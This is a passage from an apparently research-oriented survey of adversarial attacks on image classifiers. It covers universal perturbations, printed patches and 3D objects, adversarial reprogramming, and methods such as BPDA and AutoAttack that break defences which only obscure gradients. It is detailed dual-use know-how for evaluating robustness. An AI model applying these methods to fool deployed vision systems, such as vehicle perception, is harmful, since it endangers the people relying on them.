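They compared projected displacement with ℓ∞ and with DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity. They corrupted 5,000 ImageNet photographs with noise, blur, fog and other effects, in 150 combinations of type and severity. Limits on DreamSim or projected displacement could admit most of these corruptions and still exclude changes that turn one class into another, but no ℓ∞ limit could. DreamSim is harder to use as a budget, because projecting a perturbation back within its limit is slow and only approximate, and because attackers can fool similarity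 networks as they fool classifiers. Projected displacement allows exact projection, so existing gradient attacks need little change to use it.

The test was fairly easy, though, because the class-changing examples were differences between unrelated photographs, which are more obvious than replacing a goldfinch in an otherwise unchanged picture. The measure also permits blur and noise heavy enough for anyone to notice. It therefore requires only that an image still show the same thing, which is weaker than requiring it to look the same.

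### Whether real attackers have a budget

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether it makes sense for security to require that a changed input be indistinguishable from the original. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to meet this requirement, and found no convincing case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers do not mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Being hard to notice often helps attackers, but they can usually accept a visible change if a subtle one fails.

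They also pointed out that an attacker could submit unaltered images until the network makes a mistake. Several defences lower accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

Later work offers cases that fit the requirement better. The face-photograph study above concerns people who alter their own pictures to stop others from training image generators on them, and who presumably want the pictures to look normal. Someone who tampers with ballots also has reason to avoid obvious marks. But these people need changes that go unnoticed in practice, and an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit only approximates that.

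The main argument for fixed budgets is that they make results comparable. Researchers can rank two networks tested with the same norm, ε and attack, and others can repeat the test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by robust accuracy under such budgets. Muthukumar and colleagues call norm budgets a natural starting point because they are easy to compute and project onto. Gilmer and colleagues grant that measurable rules encourage follow-up research. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both their paper and the one that introduced FGSM, adds that work on small perturbations can be useful basic research. According to the paper, he and his colleagues intended the norm limit as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems.

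Defenses built for one perturbation budget have so far worked poorly against other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested the PGD-trained MNIST network, which had withstood many attempts to break it at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, against an attack that could make any change to the background but could not alter the digit or its immediate surroundings. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, usually within about six tries, and required no access to its weights.

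## One set of input weights for many inputs, 2016 to 2026

The attacks described so far train a new δ for every input. The University of Toronto loop, for example, fits 784 numbers to one picture of a 5 and then has no further use for them. If the loop loads a different image on each pass but keeps the same δ, it trains one perturbation for all of the images. The loss becomes an average over N images, and the gradient on δ is the average of their input gradients:

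∇_δ (1/N) Σ_n L(x_n + δ, y_n) = (1/N) Σ_n g_n.

Here g_n is the input gradient for image n, taken at x_n + δ. Training δ on many images resembles training a network's weights more closely than a single-image attack does, because δ can overfit its training images and needs testing on new ones. Anyone can add the finished δ to a new image without computing a gradient or having access to the network.

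In the four-input network, the margin has the same gradient for every input. The signed δ of size 0.15 therefore adds 1.05 to every margin, and flips every input whose margin lies between −1.05 and 0. It cannot flip any input the other way, because it only increases the margin where the target already wins. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so one small δ is not guaranteed to work for most images.

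### Universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that such a δ does exist for ImageNet classifiers. They used DeepFool instead of averaging gradients:

1. Start with δ = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Add δ to the next image. If the network's label has already changed, go on to another image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the shortest extra change that takes the altered image across the decision boundary.
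4. Add this change to δ and project the sum onto the budget.
5. Go through the images again until δ changes the label of a chosen share of them.

Each perturbation could change a pixel value by at most 10 grey levels (the ℓ∞ limit), which *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists as a popular choice in later work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images and tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the share of validation images whose predicted label changed, for the network that the perturbation was computed for and for the other five.

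| Perturbation computed for | Same network | Other five networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The rates on the training images were at most two percentage points higher, so the perturbations hardly overfitted. A perturbation made from only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. These rates include changes from one wrong label to another, so they somewhat overstate the loss of accuracy.

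A shared perturbation has to be larger than one made for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed 82% of GoogLeNet's labels with a universal perturbation whose ℓ2 length was limited to 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale. That limit is about 4% of the length of an average image, whereas DeepFool's perturbations for individual images averaged 0.19% on the same network. Random noise of length 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels, compared with about 85% for the universal perturbation.

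To explain the difference, they computed the shortest adversarial change for each of many images. A singular value decomposition showed that most of these changes lay close to a small set of directions. A random combination of the 100 strongest directions, again with a length of 2,000, changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images. The decision boundaries near different photographs are therefore oriented in related directions, and the algorithm finds a better combination of these directions than random selection does.

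The altered images also tended to receive one of a few "dominant" labels, although the algorithm had no target class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these classes occupy large regions of the input space. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) summarises a related explanation from Zhang and others. They found that the logits for an altered image correlate strongly with those for the perturbation alone and weakly with those for the clean image, so the network's answer depends more on the perturbation than on the image.

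Training on universal perturbations gave little protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on a mixture of clean images and images altered with ten different perturbations, then computed a new perturbation. The new one changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before the extra training. A second round raised this to 80.0%. One reason may be that many universal perturbations exist. Shuffling the training images produced perturbations that were almost at right angles to one another.

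### A second network that makes the perturbation

A universal perturbation is the same for every image. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, instead trained a second network g that takes an image and outputs an altered version of it. Here the adjustment layer is a whole network, which uses the same weights for all images but can change each one differently. Training backpropagates gradients through the fixed classifier f to its input, and from there to the weights of g.

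They wanted to move the target class t to first place while leaving the other classes in their original order. For each image, they took the classifier's probabilities, set the target's to 1.5 times the largest, and rescaled the list to add up to 1. With r for this list and d for ℓ2 distance, the loss is

β d(g(x), x) + d(f(g(x)), r).

β sets the penalty for changing the image. Baluja and Fischer trained a separate g for each target digit on MNIST, in three designs. Success rates ranged from 62% to 69% at β = 0.01 and from 89% to 96% at β = 0.001, where the digits were also more distorted.

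After training, g needs one forward pass per image and no further access to the classifier. Training g is worthwhile only if the attacker has many images to alter. The perturbations transferred poorly to other classifiers. One set that reached the target 82.5% of the time on the classifier g was trained against did so only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others, including one of the same design. When Baluja and Fischer trained g against three classifiers at once, the rates on two unseen classifiers rose to between 35% and 70%.

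On ImageNet, some of these networks learned to add nearly the same perturbation to every photograph. One whose target class was "soccer ball" added a faint ball in the same place each time. Such networks in effect learned a universal perturbation, even though their design allows a different one for each image.

### Averaging over rotations, distances and lighting

A perturbation can also be shared across many views of one object. Kurakin and colleagues tested their printed images only in cropped photographs taken nearly square-on. Changing the viewing angle weakens a perturbation further, because it moves each pixel's change to a place where the network weights it differently.

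In the four-input network, suppose the camera moves so that every value shifts one place left and the first wraps around to the end. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5) then reaches the network as (0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6), with a margin of −1.1. In terms of the original positions, the gradient of the margin changes from (2, −1, −3, 1) to (1, 2, −1, −3). The two gradients are at right angles, so the shortest successful δ for the unshifted input, with length 0.258, has no effect on the shifted margin. The shortest δ that reaches the boundary in both views is (0.207, 0.080, −0.273, −0.153), with length 0.384.

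Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such changes of view into the training. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximises the average log-probability of the target class over random transformations t:

maximise over x' the average over t of [ log p_target(t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x)) ].

The distance d compares the transformed images, which are what the network receives, in a colour space where equal distances correspond to roughly equal visible differences. λ sets the weight of d. At each step, the algorithm draws a new sample of transformations and averages their gradients. If a transformation has the form t(x') = Ax' + b, the chain rule multiplies the gradient at the network's input by the transpose of A, which carries the gradient at each transformed pixel back to the original pixels from which that pixel was computed.

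The same formula applies to three-dimensional objects, where x' is the object's texture, the colour pattern on its surface. For a given pose, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues modified a standard renderer to output these weights, and recomputed them for every new pose.

They tested the method on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the transformations included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and small brightness changes. The network classified the altered photographs as the target class under 96.4% of new random transformations. For 200 pairings of a simulated object with a target class, with the object seen from any angle, the average was 83.4%, but the results varied widely between pairings.

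Athalye and colleagues then printed two of the objects in colour on a 3D printer. Their training for these two also included camera noise, stronger changes in lighting and errors in the printed colours. They took 100 photographs of each object from different sides.

| Printed object and target | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
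| Baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. The test used only two printed objects and viewpoints chosen by hand, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on other objects. The turtle does show that a perturbation can survive changes of angle and lighting if the training includes them.

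A perturbation usually has to be larger to be robust to more transformations, as in the four-input example. In preliminary tests, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations, which are made to work on many images, were not inherently robust to transformations.

### Patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained one set of pixels over both many images and many transformations. They replaced part of the image instead of adding to it:

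x' = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p.

The mask M is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and p holds the trainable pixel values. The gradient on p is the input gradient inside the mask and zero outside it. The mask limits where the image can change, but pixels inside it can take any valid value. At each training step, Brown and colleagues put the patch on random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and updated p to raise the average log-probability of the target class.

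In "Adversarial Patch" (2017), Brown et al. trained one patch against five ImageNet classifiers together and others against single classifiers. To test transfer, they trained a patch on four of the five classifiers and tried it on the fifth. They tested each patch size by pasting the patch at random places on 400 test images. All of these patches made the classifiers predict "toaster", the target class, far more often than a real picture of a toaster of the same size did. A reliable attack on an unseen classifier still needed a much larger patch than a white-box attack on a single image would.

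In the best-known demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues had trained the patch on five classifiers, including VGG-16, so this was a white-box attack. The sticker had less effect on a phone app they had not trained it for, where it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

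Brown and colleagues believed that patches exploit the way ImageNet classifiers learn. Each training photograph has only one correct label even if it contains several things, so a network must learn to identify the most prominent one. A patch could determine the label by being more prominent than any real object. The paper does not test this explanation. Brown and colleagues also disguised some patches, for example by penalising their distance from a tie-dye pattern, and these patches kept much of their effect.

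Some recent physical attacks do not need gradients. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo vision, which judges distance by matching points between two side-by-side cameras. Regular stripes can match in several positions, so the system may choose the wrong one and misjudge the distance. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared close enough to trigger automatic braking. Conventional matching algorithms have the same weakness as AI models, and even an ordinary fence can cause the error, so the pattern need not be trained against any network. The 2024 attack on printed photographs, in contrast, did depend on gradients.

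### Reprogramming a network through its input

All of these perturbations push many inputs toward a wrong answer. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, trained one that makes an ImageNet classifier perform a different task, such as reading handwritten digits. They call it an adversarial program:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M).

W is a table of trainable numbers the size of an ImageNet picture. The mask M is 0 in the centre, where the new task's image goes, and 1 everywhere else. The tanh function, which Carlini and Wagner used to keep pixels valid, keeps each entry of P between −1 and 1, the full range of the classifier's input. There is no other limit on the size of the program. The classifier receives

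X_adv = X̃ + P,

where X̃ holds the small image in the centre and zeros around it. For Inception v3, which takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, a digit of 28 by 28 pixels leaves 265,851 trainable values in the frame.

The new task also needs a way to read the answers. Elsayed and colleagues simply assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten new classes, although the labels have nothing to do with the task. When the task was to count squares, "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. This mapping was fixed in advance, so all the training took place at the input. With label(k) for the ImageNet label assigned to class k, the loss is

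−log p_label(k)(X_adv) + λ‖W‖²,

averaged over the training images of the new task. By the chain rule, the gradient of the first term with respect to one entry of W is the input gradient times M_i(1 − P_i²), averaged over those images. They trained W with Adam for between 60,000 and 300,000 steps. The table gives the accuracy on images not used in training.

| Fixed network | Counting squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Shuffled MNIST | MNIST, random weights |
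|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 97.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 97.2% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 96.9% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 96.8% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 97.2% | 93.3% |

MNIST is an easy test, since the best linear classifier in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments got 92.6% of digits right. The results on CIFAR-10 are well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below the 95% that a network trained for the task achieves. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether no program could do better or training had failed to find a better one.

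Adversarial training made almost no difference. An Inception V3 network trained to resist attacks reached 97.5% on MNIST, the same as the ordinary network. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to ImageNet photographs, but the program is large and surrounds a different kind of image.

### Why a linear network cannot be reprogrammed

A linear network always processes its input in the same way. Suppose the first two inputs of the four-input network carry the data and the other two carry the program, θ₃ and θ₄. The margin is

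m = 2x₁ − x₂ + (−3θ₃ + θ₄).

The program only adds a constant. It can make the network output the target more often, but raising x₁ always favors the target and raising x₂ always counts against it.

ReLU units remove this restriction. Take a network with one data input x between 0 and 1 and two program inputs:

f = max(0, x + θ₁) + max(0, 1 − x + θ₂).

With θ = (0, −1), the second unit is always off and f = x. With θ = (−1, 0), the first unit is always off and f = 1 − x. Changing the program therefore changes whether the output rises or falls with x, even though the network's weights stay the same. A program for a large classifier can likewise determine which of the classifier's units respond to the data.

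It is less clear how much the classifier's original training contributes. Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the digits, which removed any resemblance to photographs, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the program does not seem to depend on the features the network learned for recognising pictures. But networks with random weights mostly did badly, so training must help in some other way. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that random weights may be poorly scaled. The untrained ResNet V2 50 reached 93.3% accuracy, so trained weights are not always necessary, at least for an easy task. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) treats the effect of training as a central open question and cites a 2021 finding that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks.

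Elsayed and colleagues were mainly concerned about the theft of computing power. Someone could, for instance, use an online photo service to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. Once a program is trained, its user needs almost no computing power to run it, because the service does the computation. The researchers also made programs that were smaller, nearly invisible or hidden inside an ordinary photograph. These still worked, but with lower accuracy. Training required white-box access, which users of such a service would not normally have.

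### Changing the input or changing the first layer

Elsayed and colleagues point out that their program is equivalent to a bias in the first layer. Let W now stand for the fixed network's first-layer weights and b for its biases. Then

W(x + δ) + b = Wx + (b + Wδ).

Adding the same δ to every input is equivalent to adding Wδ to the biases. This also holds for universal perturbations, unless the pixels are clipped afterwards. In a convolutional network, the new bias varies across the image, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer uses one bias per filter.

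Changing the weights instead of the biases can match any δ for one particular input x, provided that x is not all zeros:

ΔW = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖².

Multiplying ΔW by x gives Wδ, because xᵀx equals ‖x‖². For a different input z, the result is Wδ multiplied by x·z/‖x‖², so the weight change acts like a scaled version of δ and has no effect if z is at right angles to x.

Going from a weight change to an input change is harder. To reproduce the effect of ΔW on x, one has to solve

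Wδ = ΔWx,

which gives one equation for each unit in the first layer and one unknown for each input value. With fewer units than inputs there are usually many solutions, but even the smallest may exceed the budget or produce invalid pixels. With more units than inputs there is usually no exact solution. A convolutional layer with 64 filters that keeps the size of a CIFAR-10 image gives 65,536 equations for 3,072 unknowns. ReLU units loosen the requirement slightly, because a unit that should be off can have any value up to zero.

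Khan, Madhukar and Sharma (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching*, based an attack on this conversion. In their worked example, the input is (1/2, 1/2) and the first hidden layer computes

h₁ = max(0, i₁ + i₂), h₂ = max(0, −i₁ + 2i₂).

The hidden values are 1 and 1/2, and after two more layers the outputs are −5 and −6.5. The aim is to make the second output larger than the first.

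The method first changes the weights in a middle layer until the second output is larger than the first. It then drops the layers after that one, uses the values that the changed weights produced as the new target, and repeats these steps until it reaches the first layer. In the example, it changes the weights on the second input from (1, 2) to (−3/4, 7/8), which makes the hidden values 1/8 and 0. The outputs become −0.5 and −0.375, so the second is larger.

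The last step restores the original weights and looks for an input that gives the same hidden values:

i₁ + i₂ = 1/8, −i₁ + 2i₂ = 0.

The solution is (1/12, 1/24). Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation under constraints, finds the weight changes and solves these equations. The method does not use gradients.

The solver changes one input value by 5/12 and the other by 11/24, which is very large given that both start at 1/2. Backpropagation finds a much smaller change. Near the original input, the second output minus the first is 6i₁ − 9i₂, which starts at −1.5. A signed step of size 0.11, about a quarter of the solver's largest change, moves the input to (0.61, 0.39) and raises the difference to 0.15, slightly more than the 0.125 from the solver's input. The solver's input is so far from the original because the method fixed the hidden values at 1/8 and 0, although any pair with h₁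 more than five times h₂ would have worked here.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks with 10 to 50 units in each hidden layer. Networks this narrow have far fewer first-layer equations than input values, so the attack is more likely to fail because of the limits on the perturbation than because no solution exists. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on 72% of digits under strict limits and on 91.4% under looser ones. It changed at most 24 pixels per digit, but some by as much as 0.66 or 0.80 on a scale of 0 to 1.

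They report that the method is significantly more effective than earlier ones, mainly because it changes few pixels and its images score better on an automatic measure of naturalness. FGSM succeeded on 99% of the digits with every change limited to 0.1. FGSM's images scored worse partly because it changes every pixel, so the comparison depends heavily on whether one counts changed pixels or measures the largest change.

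## When the gradient misleads, 2018 to 2026

When a gradient attack finds no successful δ, there may be none within the budget, or the gradient may have led the search in the wrong direction. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Defensive distillation, for example, stopped several attacks only because derivatives rounded to zero. From 2018, researchers retested dozens of published defences with better attacks, and many of the reported accuracies fell sharply.

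### How a defence can spoil the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that give an attacker no useful gradient.

One cause of a misleading gradient is a step with no useful derivative. If a defence rounds pixel values to a few levels, a small change to a pixel usually has no effect, and a slightly larger one makes the rounded value jump. The derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero for the perturbation δ. The gradient is also zero when saturation makes a probability round to exactly 0 or 1.

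Randomness is another cause of misleading gradients. A network that resizes each image by a random amount, or switches off random units, has a different gradient on every run, so a step that raises the loss on one run may do nothing on the next.

Some defences run a long optimisation on the input before classifying it. Backpropagating through those steps multiplies many derivatives together, as in a very deep network, and the product can shrink toward zero or become extremely large.

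An attack with a good gradient can still fail if it stops too early. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the attack needed to converge. They object to defences that assume an attacker can run only a limited number of steps. A network is no more robust if fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Substituting a smooth function in the backward pass

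Many defences put a processing step g in front of a trained network f, so that the prediction is f(g(x)). The step usually changes the image very little, since otherwise the network would lose accuracy on ordinary images. Because g(x) is close to x, its derivative should be close to 1 on average, even if the exact derivative is zero or does not exist. An attacker can therefore run the real g in the forward pass and pretend in the backward pass that it changed nothing:

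∇_x f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The 2024 attack on printed photographs used the same idea.

Suppose a defence rounds each input of the four-input network to the nearest tenth. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5) passes through unchanged, with a margin of −1. The true gradient is zero, so FGSM and PGD from a zero start never change the input. With the substitution, the gradient of the margin is (2, −1, −3, 1) again. A signed step of 0.16 gives (0.76, 0.14, 0.64, 0.66), which the defence rounds to (0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7). This raises the margin to 0.4, and the network predicts the target class.

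Rounding gives this network slightly more protection, raising the ℓ∞ budget needed to flip the label by about 5%, from 0.143 to 0.15. An attack that relied on the true gradient would fail at any budget, making the network look completely robust.

The forward pass has to keep the real rounding. If the attacker removed it from both passes, a step of 0.145 would seem to succeed, but the defended network would round the result to (0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6), where the margin is −0.3 and the attack fails. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing g in both passes was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

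The substitute can be any smooth function that resembles the original step. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences they studied, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Digit k of l is 1 if the pixel value x exceeds k/l, and the substitute for it is

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

This function has a slope of 1 above the threshold, so the attacker gets a gradient from every digit that is switched on. (The paper recovers the digits by rounding this function down, but that would turn nearly all of them into 0. Rounding up gives the right digits.)

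Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over several random draws at each step, as in the training of the 3D-printed turtle. Against defences that optimise the input, an attacker can also search only among images that the optimisation would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as h(z), where h produces only such images, and trains z by backpropagating through f and h.

### Nine defences from one conference

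Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on the defences in nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Each attack stayed within the limit on perturbation size that the defence's designers had chosen.

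The table compares some of the published accuracies with the retests. The budget for all of them is about 8 grey levels in ℓ∞.

| Defence | Dataset | Published accuracy | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image toward more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
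| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

The designers of the random resizing defence had tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues defeated it by averaging over fresh random draws of size and position. The network gave the attacker's chosen label every time, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten runs.

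Adversarial training with thermometer encoding did worse in the retest than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. The network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoded values and, as with FGSM training, had learned to resist only that attack.

The partly successful attack was on Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. The attack worked on 45% of digits. Athalye and colleagues found perturbed digits that the generative network could itself produce, so a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged. Defense-GAN's search for the closest image was too imprecise to reproduce them exactly, which gave it some protection.

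The two defences without obfuscated gradients were PGD training and a related method, and neither lost any of its claimed robustness.

### Signs of a false result

Several of these failures were visible in the original papers. Athalye and colleagues list results that should make a researcher suspect the attack:

- **One step does better than many.** An iterative attack can do everything a single step can, so it should be at least as successful. If it is not, it has probably become stuck.
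- **An attack without the gradient does better than one with it.** Perturbations from another network had reduced the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.
- **Random search succeeds where the gradient fails.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should not turn up adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- **A larger budget does not help.** Success should rise with ε and reach 100% when there is no limit.

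The last check requires no knowledge of the defence. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic network must then give them all the same label, so its accuracy on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10%. A higher measured accuracy means the attack is flawed.

A defence can pass all of these checks and still be weak. Athalye and colleagues therefore also ask for adaptive attacks, which researchers design after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. An attacker needs only one successful method, so an image should count as correctly classified only if every attack tried fails on it.

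### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and the designers of a defence have little reason to try their hardest to break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test with no settings to adjust, and proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

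Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, the form of projected gradient descent that did well in Cinà and colleagues' comparison. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best δ found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. This would stop the oscillation in the two-input network, where steps of 0.05 kept jumping back and forth across the kink.

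One version of APGD uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a new loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on, the untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, as in the Carlini–Wagner loss. Dividing by another difference between logits makes the loss independent of their scale. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss and its gradient with respect to the image stay the same. With cross-entropy, the same change would take the derivative with respect to the correct logit from −0.13 to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second would make the loss −1 for every correctly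 classified image, leaving no gradient.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims at the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that improve its loss, so it needs only the network's output scores.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, using the budgets in those papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. They also ran nine tests on six networks with random components. All nine gave lower accuracies than published, seven of them by more than 10 points.

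The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, attacked with a perturbation budget of about 8 grey levels. The columns after the published figure give each network's accuracy under each attack alone and under all four together.

| Network | Unaltered | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
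| Adversarial training by Wang and Zhang | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Network by Atzmon and others | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The four attacks give nearly the same results on the PGD-trained network, which is good evidence that its gradients are usable. The cross-entropy attack barely works on the network by Atzmon and others because its logits are so large that nearly every entry of the gradient is zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective. In the last row, FAB never succeeds and the attack without gradients does best, which is one of the warning signs above.

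Square Attack was also the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. This fits the earlier finding that the PGD-trained MNIST network uses thresholds, which hide the gradient of dark pixels. AutoAttack lowered that network's accuracy from a published 89.6% to 88.5%.

### A defence that trains the input the other way

The anti-adversary layer of Alfarra and colleagues trains a perturbation γ for every image the network receives, toward the label the network already prefers:

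1. Run the fixed network on x and record its predicted label ŷ.
2. Start with γ = 0.
3. Take a step that lowers the loss on that label: γ ← γ − α sign(∇_γ L(f(x + γ), ŷ)).
4. Repeat step 3 once, then classify x + γ.

In the main tests, α was 0.15, so two steps can move a pixel by 0.3, or about 76 grey levels. Nobody needs to see the altered image, so γ can be much larger than an attacker's δ.

The layer requires no retraining and barely changes accuracy on ordinary images. Alfarra and colleagues added it to five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose by an average of about 19 percentage points, and from 60.5% to 79.2% for the strongest network. The layer also helped ordinary networks against attackers who could see only the output scores. One such attack reduced a network's accuracy to 4.8% without the layer and 72.7% with it.

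The four-input network shows why these gains are doubtful. On the original input, the layer lowers the target's margin by 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, from −1 to −3.1. If an attacker first applies the signed step of 0.15, the margin is 0.05 before the layer acts. The predicted label is now the target, so the layer raises the margin to 2.15, making the network more confident in the wrong answer. Any δ that fools the network alone also fools the network with the layer.

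Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that under an attack designed for the layer, robust accuracy may be no higher than that of the original network. They call this the least realistic situation, because the attacker needs full knowledge of the system, and recommend judging a defence against weaker attackers too.

A retest by Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, undermines that argument. They attacked the strongest network with RayS, which uses only the predicted label and requires no knowledge of the weights or the defence. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had tried an attack of this type and measured 86.0% in both cases, close to the 88% for unaltered images, which suggests that their attack hardly worked.

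Perturbations computed on the network without the layer, using only the cross-entropy loss, lowered accuracy further, to 63.7% in both cases. AutoAttack had already reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 60.5%, and the same perturbations should work with the layer in place, so the layer actually adds almost nothing to robust accuracy.

Croce and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the layer making the network highly confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and causes numerical problems for attacks that use gradients or scores. The DLR loss should cope with large logits, but accuracy was still 81.5% when Alfarra and colleagues attacked with it, so high confidence may not fully explain the result. The layer also moves the image far from where the attacker placed it, and a gradient computed there may be of little use at the original position.

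### Other defences that adjust each input

The same retest covered eight more defences that run an optimisation while classifying an image. The table shows five of the nine defences, all tested on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| What the defence does | Published | Retest | Same network without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in the predicted label (anti-adversary layer) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
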